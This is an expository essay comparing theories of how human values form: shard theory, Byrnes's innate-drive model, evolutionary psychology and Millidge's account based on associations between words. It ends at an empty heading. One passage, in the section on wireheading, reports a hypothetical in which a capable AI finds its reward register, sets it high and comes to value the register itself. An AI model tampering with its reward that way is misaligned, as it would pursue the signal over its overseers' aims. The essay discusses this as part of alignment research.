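Pope also argues that the process that forms values must be robust. Blind people receive very different input from sighted people, yet he sees hardly any difference in their morals. He also says that people who have lived with one brain hemisphere since shortly after birth behave much like everyone else. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared the brain for either case. These cases are a good reason to doubt that values depend on the exact wiring of the cortex. But they don't favour shard theory over a theory in which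 values come mostly from inborn drives, because blindness and the loss of a hemisphere leave the deeper circuits behind those drives largely intact.

Shard theory allows for genetic influence on values. Pope's starting guess for any behavioural trait is that about half of the influence is genetic. He thinks genes affect what people like mainly by affecting what they find rewarding. For example, a child whose genes make sugar unusually rewarding will probably grow up fonder of ice cream than her friends.

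### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner illustrate the theory with a baby who learns to like apple juice. They suppose the genome builds a circuit that produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. They acknowledge that the details are speculative, but the story shows how a crude reward could lead to something more like a value.

At first, the baby has no useful world model. She happens to grab a pouch of juice in front of her, and some of the juice ends up in her mouth. The reward strengthens the link between seeing the pouch and moving her arm towards it. After this happens several times, she reaches for a pouch whenever she sees one straight ahead. This is only a reflex, so juice behind her has no effect on what she does.

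Meanwhile, learning to predict her surroundings is giving her a rough model of them, and she can now represent a pouch that she cannot see. One day, when there is juice behind her, she happens to turn around and see the pouch. This triggers the old reflex, and she is rewarded. Because she turned around shortly before the reward, she becomes more likely to do so when she believes there is juice behind her. Her behaviour now depends on what she believes about the room as well as on what she sees.

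She then learns to plan in a crude way. She has already learned to predict what her movements do, for example that crawling around the sofa brings the other side into view. Suppose a simple rule forms in her brain: if a movement is likely to bring juice into view, make it. Following the rule often leads to sugar, so reward strengthens it. With enough rules like this, she can get to the juice by a route she has never taken before.

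These influences on her behaviour all trace back to similar events, in which she drank juice and tasted sugar, and together they make up her "juice shard". *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* compares such a collection to a tree. The trunk is the action that leads straight to reward, such as sipping, and the branches are actions that lead towards the trunk, such as turning around or crawling past the sofa. Few people would list doughnuts among their values, so Pope and Turner speak of a "doughnut shard" rather than a doughnut value.

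Other shards form at the same time, perhaps one for toys and one for friendly adults, and they can conflict. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards her father, then back towards the juice gets neither. Reward therefore reinforces settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this process metaphorically as "bidding". When the juice shard is active, it makes the brain more likely to adopt plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice. The shard for friendly adults does the same for plans that end with her reaching her father.

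The theory does not specify what form these bids take or how the brain combines them. It also leaves open whether the same shard both brings a plan to mind and favours it over others. When Filan asked about this, Pope said he had no evidence for preferring one answer.

### Why the baby comes to value juice and not reward

Pope and Turner argue that the baby doesn't learn to want reward itself, even though reward drives all her learning, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. In her case, these include recognising the pouch, believing that it is behind her and predicting that turning will bring it into view. She doesn't know that she has reward circuitry, so she had no thoughts about it for credit assignment to strengthen.

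Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes a person's values. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* adds that reward doesn't have to resemble the values it shapes, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

This is how the theory explains why most people don't want to "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward centres directly, for example with a wire in the brain. If people wanted reward above all else, they should find the idea very attractive. Suppose the baby has grown up, still likes juice and understands exactly what the wire would do. Her juice shard favours plans in which she drinks juice, and she can predict that she would drink less of it after the operation, so the shard pushes her away from the wire. Her concern for her friends and her work does the same, since she would probably neglect them too. Pope makes a similar point about brain surgery that would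 completely convince someone that everything is fine. People don't want it because they want things to actually go well.

However, this only explains why people are reluctant to start wireheading. If someone did try the wire, the stimulation would strongly reinforce whatever had led her to use it, so the theory suggests that she would want it much more afterwards. Similarly, people can become addicted to a drug they did not crave before trying it.

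The explanation also depends on the order in which people learn things. The baby cares about juice long before she can think about reward. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how this could go differently in an AI system. A very capable system with a strong built-in tendency to explore might learn that it has a register storing its reward, become curious about the register and set it to a high value. It could then come to care about the register itself. The essay considers this outcome plausible but lists eight conditions that would all have to hold. Researchers disagree about whether learners of this kind usually come to pursue reward, and Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that they do not.

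### A worked example

A very simple learner shows how one reward can create an influence that depends on context. This example is an illustration and does not use Pope and Turner's own notation. Suppose a girl either reaches for juice or does not. Two features describe her context: x₁ is 1 if she is thirsty and 0 if she is not, and x₂ is 1 if she is in the kitchen and 0 if she is elsewhere. Each feature has a weight, and the chance that she reaches is:

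p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

This is a logistic policy. Both weights start at zero, so at first she reaches half the time in every context. When she does reach, a standard reinforcement learning rule changes each weight:

change in weight = learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × x

Suppose she is thirsty in the kitchen, reaches for the juice and gets one unit of reward. With a learning rate of 1, each weight increases by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5). Her chances of reaching for the juice are now as follows.

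| Context | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, in the kitchen | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Thirsty, elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| In the kitchen, not thirsty | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Neither thirsty nor in the kitchen | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reward has the largest effect in the context where she received it, a smaller effect in contexts with only one of the same two features, and no effect in contexts with neither. A second reward in the same context would raise the top figure to 0.82 and the two middle figures to 0.68.

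The formula for p contains her thirst and her location but not the reward, which only appears in the learning rule. If the juice stopped bringing any reward, the weights would not change, and she would keep reaching for it as often as before. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* points out that some learning algorithms behave like this when reward disappears. A learner that uses the prediction error would gradually stop reaching, because the error is negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive. People often give up activities that no longer bring them anything, so the brain is probably more like the second learner.

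The girl in this example has no way to represent reward, so the example cannot show that people don't learn to want it. If she had a third feature, "expects reward", which was also 1 when she reached, its weight would rise by 0.5 like the others. Expecting reward would then make her more likely to act. So Pope and Turner's argument depends on which thoughts are active when a reward arrives. It is strongest for babies and weaker for adults, who can think about how good something will feel.

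### Why behaviour might split into shards

A shard is like a cached value, except that it stores a tendency to act instead of an estimate. Caching takes little computation, which helps explain why the learner repeats what reward has strengthened rather than aiming at reward itself.

Caching also makes it easy for different behaviours to develop in different contexts. The learning rule multiplies the change in a weight by x, so a reward does not change the weights of absent features. What happens to the girl in the kitchen therefore does not affect the weights of features that occur only at school.

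Penalties can separate contexts further. Suppose the girl is thirsty in the garage, reaches for a bottle and tastes something foul, which gives a reward of −1. The weight on thirst falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, while the weight on being in the kitchen stays at 0.5. Her chance of reaching when thirsty elsewhere falls to 0.53, but it is still 0.62 when she is in the kitchen but not thirsty. After two experiences, her behaviour depends more on where she is than on whether she is thirsty.

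Shard theory suggests that learning produces fairly separate circuits, each responsible for a kind of behaviour that brought reward in the past. A circuit becomes active when the present situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded, and it then competes with other circuits to influence what the person does.

A brain might instead do most of its processing to identify the situation and then select a single action, so different behaviours would never compete. Or each reward might slightly change the whole network, so that no part of it was particularly related to juice.

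Artificial neural networks provide mixed evidence on this point. In some networks that recognise images, detectors for curves contribute to detectors for fur, which contribute to detectors for dogs, and the parts are so intertwined that they are hard to separate. In language models, researchers have found some circuits that are more independent, such as ones that continue a repeated pattern. But these networks learned mostly from labelled images or by predicting text, so they are not a direct test of what reward does.

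Psychologists have shown that competing responses can be active in people at the same time. In the Stroop task, participants name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, because they also have a strong tendency to read the word. This fits the idea of bidding, but it also fits a brain with one system for habits and another for deliberate choice, so it doesn't show that people have many shards.

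### Altruism, temptation and other familiar behaviour

Pope and Turner argue that shard theory explains several things that are puzzling if people have one fixed set of goals, such as why people tend to be more altruistic towards those nearby. If the man at the pond often earned smiles or praise as a boy for comforting others, such as his crying classmate, those rewards would have built a shard that responds strongly to visible distress. The drowning child has far more in common with those early experiences than the charity's letter does.

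If this is right, people with different histories of reward should respond differently. For example, a woman whose parents praised her for packing parcels for famine relief should be more likely to give to the charity. But nobody has a record of all the rewards in a person's childhood, so it is easy to imagine a childhood that would explain almost any pattern of generosity.

Pope and Turner deny that shard theory can explain anything. They imagine someone claiming that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Shard theory gives a reason to doubt this, because it is hard to think of common experiences in which reward would have strengthened timidity near sunflowers. This reply is fair, but most other theories of human values would also give reason to doubt the claim.

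Shard theory explains Milgram's results in a similar way. Most people have often been rewarded for obeying parents and teachers, usually when the adult was present. An experimenter in the room resembles those adults more than one on the telephone does, which fits the finding that fewer participants obeyed orders given by telephone.

Temptation is perhaps the theory's best example. A shopper who wants to eat less sugar may take a longer route through the supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. Pope and Turner think this would be strange if he had fixed utilities for sweets and health, because he could walk down the aisle and buy sweets only if they were worth it. In the AXRP interview, Filan describes someone who doesn't want an Oreo near her because she knows she would want to eat it. Pope answers that different influences are active in her in different contexts. When she thinks about her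 health in general, the influences that favour health lead her to keep the biscuits out of sight, so that the influences that favour eating them never become strong.

Some invented numbers show why this makes sense. Suppose the shopper's concern for his health always pushes against buying sweets with a strength of 2, while his liking for sweets has a strength of 0.5 when he cannot see any and 3 when he can. Applying the same logistic formula to the difference gives a 0.18 chance that he buys sweets when he is away from the aisle and a 0.73 chance when he is in it. His concern for health is stronger while he chooses his route, so if he can predict what he would do in the aisle, he has a good reason to avoid it.

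A utility function can still describe his preferences consistently, since resisting temptation is unpleasant and avoiding the aisle saves him the effort. But this doesn't explain why seeing sweets makes them so much harder to resist. Shard theory traces this to the many times he saw sweets and then enjoyed eating them.

In framing effects, people's answers depend on how a question is worded. According to shard theory, this happens because different wordings create different mental contexts, which activate different shards. Pope and Turner also mention people who hesitate to drink from a cup that they themselves labeled "poison". They know the drink is safe, but the word is still part of the context and has some influence.

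The theory also offers a reason why people cannot list all their values. Suppose a woman pictures happy people and decides that all she wants is for everyone to feel joy. Then a friend asks whether she would give mourners at a funeral a drug to make them cheerful, and she finds that she would not. On Pope and Turner's account, the question created a new context and activated shards that had played no part in her decision. Moral philosophers do something similar when they look for counterexamples. Nobody can go through every context, so any list is likely to leave something out.

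However, people's inability to list their values is not strong evidence that those values consist of shards. Most people cannot list their language's grammatical rules either, though they follow them consistently. A person could have one settled but very complicated ranking of outcomes and still be unable to describe it.

The theory has more trouble explaining cases in which a principle overrides an immediate desire. Filan told Pope that he is a vegan and turns down meat for moral reasons, not because he dislikes the taste. Pope replied that this was unusual and suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead some to extend their moral concern from humans to fish and other animals. Thinking about a principle can also activate a shard, since context includes a person's own thoughts. But Filan's case is less unusual than Pope implies, since many people fast,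 follow religious food laws or give up alcohol on principle, often with the food or drink in front of them. A complete theory would have to explain how an abstract idea becomes strong enough to override an immediate desire.

### Shards and subagents

A shard can be as simple as the baby's tendency to reach for a pouch. Pope and Turner warn against picturing shards as little people inside the head, which talk of shards bidding against each other can suggest. A full subagent would have its own goals and world model, and would plan how to achieve those goals. A shard, even one that influences complicated plans, relies on the same world model and planning ability as the rest of the brain. Some supporters think that shards that plan ahead gradually gain control over those that don't.

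Similar models of the mind predate shard theory. Sotala's (2019) *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals. One essay in the series, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as having many parts. Some of these parts, called "protectors", try to keep the person out of situations that were once disastrous.

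His example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. A protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult, he agrees to so much that he has no time for himself, so another protector makes him avoid people who might ask for something. When this is not enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

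Sotala also uses the idea of bidding, which he takes from research on the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions. On one model, different brain systems send the basal ganglia signals for or against an action. As one signal gets stronger, the basal ganglia suppress competing signals until one action is selected. Sotala imagines a diner in Jurassic Park. While he eats, his hunger system keeps his threat system suppressed. When two velociraptors burst through the window, the threat system sends a much stronger signal, the basal ganglia suppress the hunger system instead, and he runs.

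Sotala uses this model to explain akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. A shard theorist could accept nearly all of his explanation. In one of his examples, a man checks his phone whenever he is bored, although he thinks he has better ideas when he lets his mind wander. Boredom triggers the habit, and the occasional interesting post rewards it. The man may conclude that he should stop, but this conclusion is only one influence among several, and the habit has been rewarded many times.

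The essay also quotes a story from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) that resembles the example of the sweets aisle. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. He could not simply decide to be angry, but imagining this made him angry enough to stay awake and keep working. The shopper does the reverse when he avoids a sight that would activate an unwanted influence.

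The two accounts differ mainly in where the parts come from. Sotala's subagents can include evolved systems for hunger and danger as well as learned habits. In shard theory, only reward circuits and a few reflexes are inborn, and learning builds the rest. Shard theory is more specific because every shard must trace back to past reinforcement events.

Protectors are also usually more sophisticated than a simple shard, because they anticipate disasters and act to prevent them. But Sotala calls the phone habit a "subagent" too, so this difference is partly about terminology.

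They also emphasise different ways of changing. Sotala thinks that people can return to the memory that created a protector and discover that the danger has passed. If Eric realises that nobody will punish him for disagreeing any more, the protector can relax. In Pope and Turner's basic story, shards change through new reinforcement events, such as Eric saying no to a colleague and finding that she takes it well. Revisiting a memory might also produce reinforcement, but their story does not explain how.

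### What Pope and Turner leave out

Pope and Turner acknowledge several gaps in their account, including moral reflection. A woman may read a book, think about it for a week and decide that eating meat is wrong, although nothing outside her has rewarded the conclusion. In the AXRP interview, Pope suggests that parts of the brain learn to assess thoughts and reward them directly. For example, someone who notices that she is thinking rudely may have learned influences that push her towards kinder thoughts. Such internal rewards could help explain reflection, but they also make the theory harder to check because observers cannot see them.

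They also leave out imitation and the gradual absorption of culture. A boy may come to despise a neighbouring town because his father does, without any obvious reward. His father's approval may have been a reward that nobody noticed, but if people can acquire values simply by copying others, reward is not the only thing that shapes what they care about.

The 2022 account does not cover learned reinforcers either, which become rewarding because they regularly come before a reward. Pope gives the example of a dog trainer who makes a particular sound before each treat. Eventually the sound itself becomes rewarding, and the trainer can use it to teach the dog something else. Pope now includes this process in his picture of the brain. It greatly extends what the theory can explain, since money and praise could also build shards once a person has learned to find them rewarding. But it also makes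 the reward signal partly dependent on learning, so a list of inborn rewards would not be enough to predict what someone will value.

Perhaps the theory's most serious gap is in explaining social emotions, since many of the things people care about most involve what others think and feel. Pope and Turner give the example of someone who sends a drunken text message and later feels embarrassed. The embarrassment seems to act as a penalty, making her less likely to do it again. The baby's reward for juice was easy to explain because taste buds detect sugar, but no sense organ detects an embarrassing message, and there were no text messages when the human brain evolved. Something in her brain must connect her understanding of what she has done to the circuits that produce the penalty, and Pope and Turner say they don't yet know how this works.

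## Innate drives attached to learned concepts

Steven Byrnes has spent several years working on how something like an embarrassing text message can set off a penalty in the brain, a problem that Pope and Turner leave open. Like them, he thinks that people learn their concepts and that inborn circuits produce reward. But in his account these circuits are more elaborate and keep evaluating a person's thoughts throughout life.

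### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings and adjusts them through training. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is much smaller, and the genome specifies what its circuits do. It produces innate drives such as hunger, along with reactions such as flinching and goosebumps.

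These circuits can be very specific. When an animal is undernourished, one group of cells in the hypothalamus creates a feeling of hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. The same cells also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects similar small circuits to underlie social drives.

The two subsystems interact whenever someone thinks. Suppose a woman considers going out for lunch. Her cortex produces the thought, and learned predictors that Byrnes calls "thought assessors" estimate how her body will react to it. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with signals from her body and gives the thought a positive or negative value. If the value is positive, she tends to keep the thought and act on it. After lunch, the same thought loses its appeal because her stomach now sends different signals.

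The steering subsystem cannot interpret most thoughts. In *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. To feel insulted, he has to understand grammar, politics and Rita. He learned all of this during his life, and it exists in his cortex as unlabelled patterns of activity. The genome cannot connect those patterns to an inborn reaction, because the cells that will represent Rita are not determined in advance.

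Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Learning requires a signal that marks right and wrong answers, so anyone who says the brain learns the connection must also explain what produces that signal. He admits that one could instead drop the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, but he thinks there is a better solution.

### How a circuit can respond to something it cannot recognise

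Byrnes starts with the fear of spiders. He supposes that a brainstem circuit reacts to small, skittering shapes. Such a circuit would make mistakes, reacting to centipedes and missing spiders that sit still. It also could not explain why people get nervous when someone tells them a spider is behind them.

His solution is a learned predictor of the inborn reaction. It receives whatever the cortex is currently representing and predicts whether the reaction is about to occur. The steering subsystem then supplies the correct answer, and the predictor adjusts its connections to reduce the error. The predictor's output always goes to the same place in the steering subsystem, so the circuit there can respond without information about which concept caused the output.

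A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a crude face detector could train a response to people. Suppose a baby's brainstem sends a signal of 1 when a face-like pattern is in view and 0 when it is not. Let x be 1 when the baby is thinking of her mother and 0 otherwise. The predictor's forecast is a weight multiplied by x, and it learns by this rule:

change in weight = learning rate × (detector signal − forecast) × x

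The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. When the baby's mother leans over the cot, the detector sends a 1, the forecast is 0, and the weight rises to 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after a second visit and 0.875 after a third. Then the mother sings in the next room. The baby can't see her, but the song makes the baby think of her, so the predictor sends a signal of 0.875 and the inborn circuit for reacting to people responds.

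However, the detector sends a 0 while her mother sings. If the predictor kept learning, one song would reduce the weight to about 0.44, and after a few more the voice would have almost no effect. Byrnes suggests two ways the brain could avoid this. It could allow this kind of learning only when a person is attending to what is in front of her. The steering subsystem could also accept the predictor's output in place of the detector's signal, so that no error arises. A person who sees a large spider and closes her eyes therefore stays frightened.

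Attention also affects which thought the predictor learns from. If a man is daydreaming about a concert when a spider runs across the floor, he should learn to fear spiders, not concerts. Byrnes proposes that the inborn reaction pulls the man's attention to the spider before the predictor updates.

There is good evidence that humans are born with a crude preference for faces. In *Newborns' Preferential Tracking of Face-like Stimuli and Its Subsequent Decline* (1991), Mark Johnson and colleagues moved simple drawings in front of newborn babies. The babies turned further to follow a face-like pattern than one with the same features scrambled. This supports the first step in Byrnes's example, but it does not show that the detector trains later responses to people.

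### Imprinting in chicks

Chicks and goslings learn to follow a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching, usually their mother. Biologists call this filial imprinting. Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the bird's brain picks out anything roughly like a mother and trains a predictor to recognise it. When the sensitive period ends, the predictor stops learning. Its output then produces reward when the bird is near its mother or planning to get near her.

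Experiments on chicks separate an inborn preference from a learned one. Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn raised chicks in the dark and then showed them either a rotating red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen (*Interaction between Acquired Preferences and Developing Predispositions during Imprinting*, 1985). Two hours later, the chicks tended to prefer the object they had seen. A day later, the preference for the fowl had grown in both groups and had also appeared in chicks that had seen neither object.

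In *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks* (1988), Johnson and Horn tested what this inborn preference responds to. Chicks preferred an intact stuffed fowl to one with jumbled parts, but the preference vanished if the jumbled version kept its head and neck. They also approached a stuffed duck or polecat as readily as the fowl, so the inborn detector is crude.

Horn and his colleagues also damaged a small region of the forebrain in some chicks. These chicks had trouble learning to prefer a red box, or one particular hen over another, but they still approached hens in general. The region is therefore necessary for the learned preferences but not for the inborn preference for hens.

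These results support Byrnes's division between a crude inborn detector and a separate learning mechanism. They fit less well with his claim that the detector trains the learning mechanism, because chicks also imprint on a red box, which has no head or neck. Some simpler signal, such as movement, may start the learning, while the preference for heads and necks keeps chicks close to hens so that they learn about the right object. The sensitive period is also more flexible than Byrnes suggests, since chicks kept in the dark can imprint later than others. Byrnes says he has not read deeply about imprinting and uses it mainly to practise working out such mechanisms.

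### How the brain might detect other people's feelings

A face detector can signal to the steering subsystem that someone is there, but not how that person feels. As a solution, Byrnes suggests in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking all turn on a single signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". Learned predictors allow this signal to turn on even when the other person is absent.

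Suppose a man is talking to his boss, Zoe. Most of the time, his cortex's model of bodily feelings follows his own body, and a predictor learns that when he feels tense, his body is tense. When he looks at Zoe, the signal for another person turns on and draws his attention away from his own body for a fraction of a second. His model of feelings then settles on whatever fits his other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she looks tense, the idea of tension becomes active, and the predictor fires as it would if he were tense. Because that signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the tension as hers.

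Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is much briefer than ordinary empathy and doesn't have to lead to kindness, since envy and pleasure at a rival's misfortune also depend on detecting how someone feels. The mechanism works only for feelings. If the man imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his hypothalamus can't use that information.

Byrnes then proposes a "compassion/spite circuit" that turns other people's feelings into reward. Leaving out several complications, it works like this:

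reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and apparent pleasure is negative if the other person seems to be suffering. Importance reflects how strongly the encounter arouses the person who is reacting. If a friend has a friendliness of 1, an importance of 0.5 and an apparent pleasure of −0.8, the reward is −0.4. If the sufferer is an enemy with a friendliness of −1 and the other values are the same, the reward is +0.4.

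On this account, the man at the pond sees and hears a child in distress, which produces a strong negative reward that lasts until the child is safe. The charity's letter may never make him picture a child. If it does, the feeling is weaker, and he can end it by throwing the letter away. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that sympathy generally motivates people both to relieve suffering and to avoid noticing it. Musen's typhoon experiment is harder to explain with this circuit, because participants felt less obliged to help when they imagined the same scene on live video.

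### Approval as a reward

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes us want others to like and admire us. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with us, turns to face us or calls out to us. At these moments the other person is usually thinking about us, so credit assignment tends to strengthen our thoughts about how others feel towards us, as well as our thoughts about how they feel in general.

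In 2025 Byrnes divided the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want her to be happy | Approval: you want her to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy her suffering | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

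Approval reward could explain the example of the drunken text message. The next morning, the woman who sent it imagines a friend reading it and wincing. Her brain represents a person she likes as displeased while thinking about her, so the circuit produces a penalty. The friend doesn't have to reply, because in Byrnes's account a thought alone can trigger reward or punishment.

In a second post in 2025, on approval, Byrnes argues that people imagine how they look to others, perhaps thousands of times a day, because each thought can bring a little reward. They come to want whatever the people they admire would approve of, which could be honesty or baggy jeans. This also gives them a reason to follow norms in private, at least until experience convinces them that nobody will find out.

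*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval has reinforced behaviour since early in human history. But approval might reinforce behaviour without being an innate reward. A baby's parents often smile as they feed and comfort her, so smiles could become a learned reinforcer, like the dog trainer's sound.

Byrnes gives several reasons to think that the desire for approval is innate. Children want admiration from an early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help them more. Like hunger, the desire also seems to exist in every culture and to vary among people within each one. These everyday observations make an innate drive plausible, but they don't rule out a learned desire for parents' approval that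 later extends to film stars.

Byrnes is very confident that inborn detectors and learned predictors exist, fairly confident in his account of how people read each other's feelings, and much less confident about the compassion/spite circuit. Nobody has identified cells in the human brain that mark people as friends or enemies. Some rats free other rats from traps, mainly those they are friendly with, which fits the circuit. But Byrnes notes that they might do this simply because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. In a 2026 preprint, he was still revising the proposal and calling it a sketch.

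### Where Byrnes and shard theory disagree

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of shard theory that contrasted it with Byrnes's model. He wrote that shard theory allows only rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions to be innate, while Byrnes's steering subsystem also contains social instincts and complex drives such as disgust. Byrnes replied that this was confused, because he more or less agrees with the limits Chan attributed to shard theory.

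Byrnes used disgust as an example. The bodily reaction is innate, but a person learns the concept of disgust and which things to find disgusting. A predictor links those things to the reaction, while a hardwired circuit can still respond directly to a foul taste or smell. Byrnes was unsure how much of obedience to authority was innate. Ordinary reinforcement could teach a child not to annoy a stronger classmate, though simple inborn reactions might also help to create hierarchies.

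Both theories limit what is innate to much the same kinds of things, but they differ over how many innate signals there are and how specific those signals are. Pope and Turner describe the reward circuitry as crude. Byrnes thinks it includes dozens of drives, and has guessed that fully describing them would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. CHAI's summary of shard theory assumes that a friend's smile is rewarding and can build a "friendship shard", whereas Byrnes is trying to explain why the smile is rewarding.

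Shard theory and Byrnes's account also differ over why a value persists, though both allow reward to change people throughout life. In shard theory, a shard can favour a plan simply because of past reinforcement, regardless of how the reward circuits would respond to the plan now. For Byrnes, a desire is a learned concept that seems good because it was active just before a reward, and it fades quickly if it stops predicting reward. In his account, the steering subsystem also responds to each thought as it occurs.

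Suppose a woman finds an old friend's happiness rewarding, and an illness disables the brain circuit that makes it so. According to shard theory, she should keep wanting him to be happy until new experiences change her, but according to Byrnes, the thought of his happiness should soon lose its appeal. Some evidence on hunger and thirst supports an immediate role for innate circuits. For example, rats that are short of salt suddenly seek out a cue for salt that they used to avoid. It is less clear that values such as friendship depend on these circuits in the same way.

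In one experiment, psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about someone's happiness after it was repeatedly linked with rewards for themselves, and the effect continued when the rewards stopped. Shard theory would predict this. But Byrnes could reply that the rewards made participants see the person as a friend, so that her happiness became rewarding in itself.

The theories may also differ less than they appear to. Chan notes that shard theorists disagree about whether the reward circuitry can depend on the world model. If it can, thoughts can trigger reward in shard theory too, and the main remaining question is how much of that response evolution specified.

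### Specialised adaptations

Many evolutionary psychologists think evolution specified far more. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve a problem human ancestors often faced, such as choosing a mate or detecting cheats. Geoffrey Miller, who cites twin studies against shard theory, takes a similar view.

One of their best-supported examples is how people recognise close relatives. In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides surveyed about 600 people about their siblings. Older siblings can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a relative. Younger siblings weren't alive to see this happen with older ones, so the researchers expected them to rely on how long they had lived together. Among people who lacked the stronger evidence, those who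 had lived with a sibling for longer did more favours for that sibling and were more disgusted by the idea of sex with them.

A mechanism for recognising relatives explains both results, since helping siblings and avoiding having children with them would both be advantageous. Ordinary reward learning could explain the favours, because children who grow up together share many pleasant experiences, but it explains the disgust less well. Cultural rules against incest are another possible explanation, but they don't easily explain what Arthur Wolf found in Taiwan, where some families adopted a girl to marry their son and raised the two together. Although their families encouraged the match, these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met when they were older.

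The main objection is that evidence of what a mechanism does is weak evidence of how specialised it is. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed adults who had grown up together in Israeli communes, many remembered being attracted to their companions, so growing up together does not reliably prevent attraction. Even if kin detection is an adaptation, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular brother. A crude signal, such as the sight of one's mother nursing a baby, might train a response to him, which would make kin detection an example of the process Byrnes describes.

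The case for specialisation is weaker for moral and social rules. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed "norm system", a set of mental mechanisms dedicated to learning a community's rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes argues that people do not genetically inherit such specialised mechanisms. In her view, they inherit general learning processes that many species use for other purposes, and children acquire the parts specific to norms from the people around them.

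## Values learned from culture, imitation and prediction

Children have to learn the content of their community's rules from other people, whether or not Heyes is right about norm psychology. Mourners wear black in one country and white in another, a difference that isn't genetic and that few children discover by trial and error. Many researchers think people acquire most of their abstract values in the same way. On this view, a girl learns to care about honesty, patriotism or respect for elders from what others do, say and approve of, and reward plays a smaller part than in shard theory. These are values in the psychologists' sense, though the theories below also try to explain why people apply them so unevenly.

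### Values as associations between words

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives a detailed version of this view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He borrows heavily from shard theory and from Byrnes, and he warns that many of the details are probably wrong. Like Pope and Turner, he thinks reward builds separate habits for meeting basic needs such as food and warmth, but he differs from them mainly over abstract values.

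Millidge thinks a child learns language largely by predicting it, much as a language model does. Her world model represents each concept as a position in a space, and concepts that occur in similar contexts end up close together. Adults constantly talk about values to judge each other and to instruct children, so concepts such as "honest" and "selfish" become prominent in her world model. She can then predict what people will call good without necessarily caring about it.

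Her motivation comes from a learned "reward model", which estimates how rewarding each concept is. The estimate for "good" is already high, and the model gives similar estimates to nearby concepts. A concept that moves closer to "good" therefore becomes more attractive.

For example, suppose the reward model scores concepts by their position on one line, with "decent" at 0.9 and "recycling" at 0.1. Each time the girl hears someone mention the two together, "recycling" moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards "decent". Its score rises to 0.18 after the first mention and about 0.62 after the tenth, although nobody has rewarded her for recycling. Past rewards may still explain why she likes the idea of being decent.

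Millidge uses this process to explain why people's opinions on unrelated political issues often go together. Someone who supports one policy keeps hearing its supporters praise another, until the second seems good too. The process could also explain how a woman can give up meat after reading a book, a case that Pope and Turner's basic story does not cover. The book changes what she associates with eating meat, and her reward model responds to the new associations.

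These associations matter most when basic needs are not pressing. A starving man looks for food, but a well-fed man in a rich country has few strong rewards to guide him. When he considers what he should do, his world model produces whatever his culture has linked to "should". Millidge adds that the cortex sends signals to the brain areas that produce dopamine, so a thought that fits someone's values might itself produce reward and gradually train new habits.

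This account predicts that values depend on context, because different situations bring different associations to mind. Almost every story the man at the pond has heard about a drowning child involves a rescue, whereas charity letters arrive with bills and advertisements. His habits can also conflict with his ideals, since habits change slowly and rewards from meeting basic needs may have shaped them.

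One of Millidge's firmer predictions is that cultural roles lose their power when they demand great sacrifices or threaten basic needs. Some historical cases fit this poorly. In seventeenth-century Russia, for example, religious dissenters accepted severe persecution rather than cross themselves with three fingers instead of two. Millidge could reply that belonging to their community, or the hope of salvation, had become rewarding enough to outweigh the danger, but if such rewards can always outweigh danger, the prediction rules out very little.

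### Acting by completing a pattern

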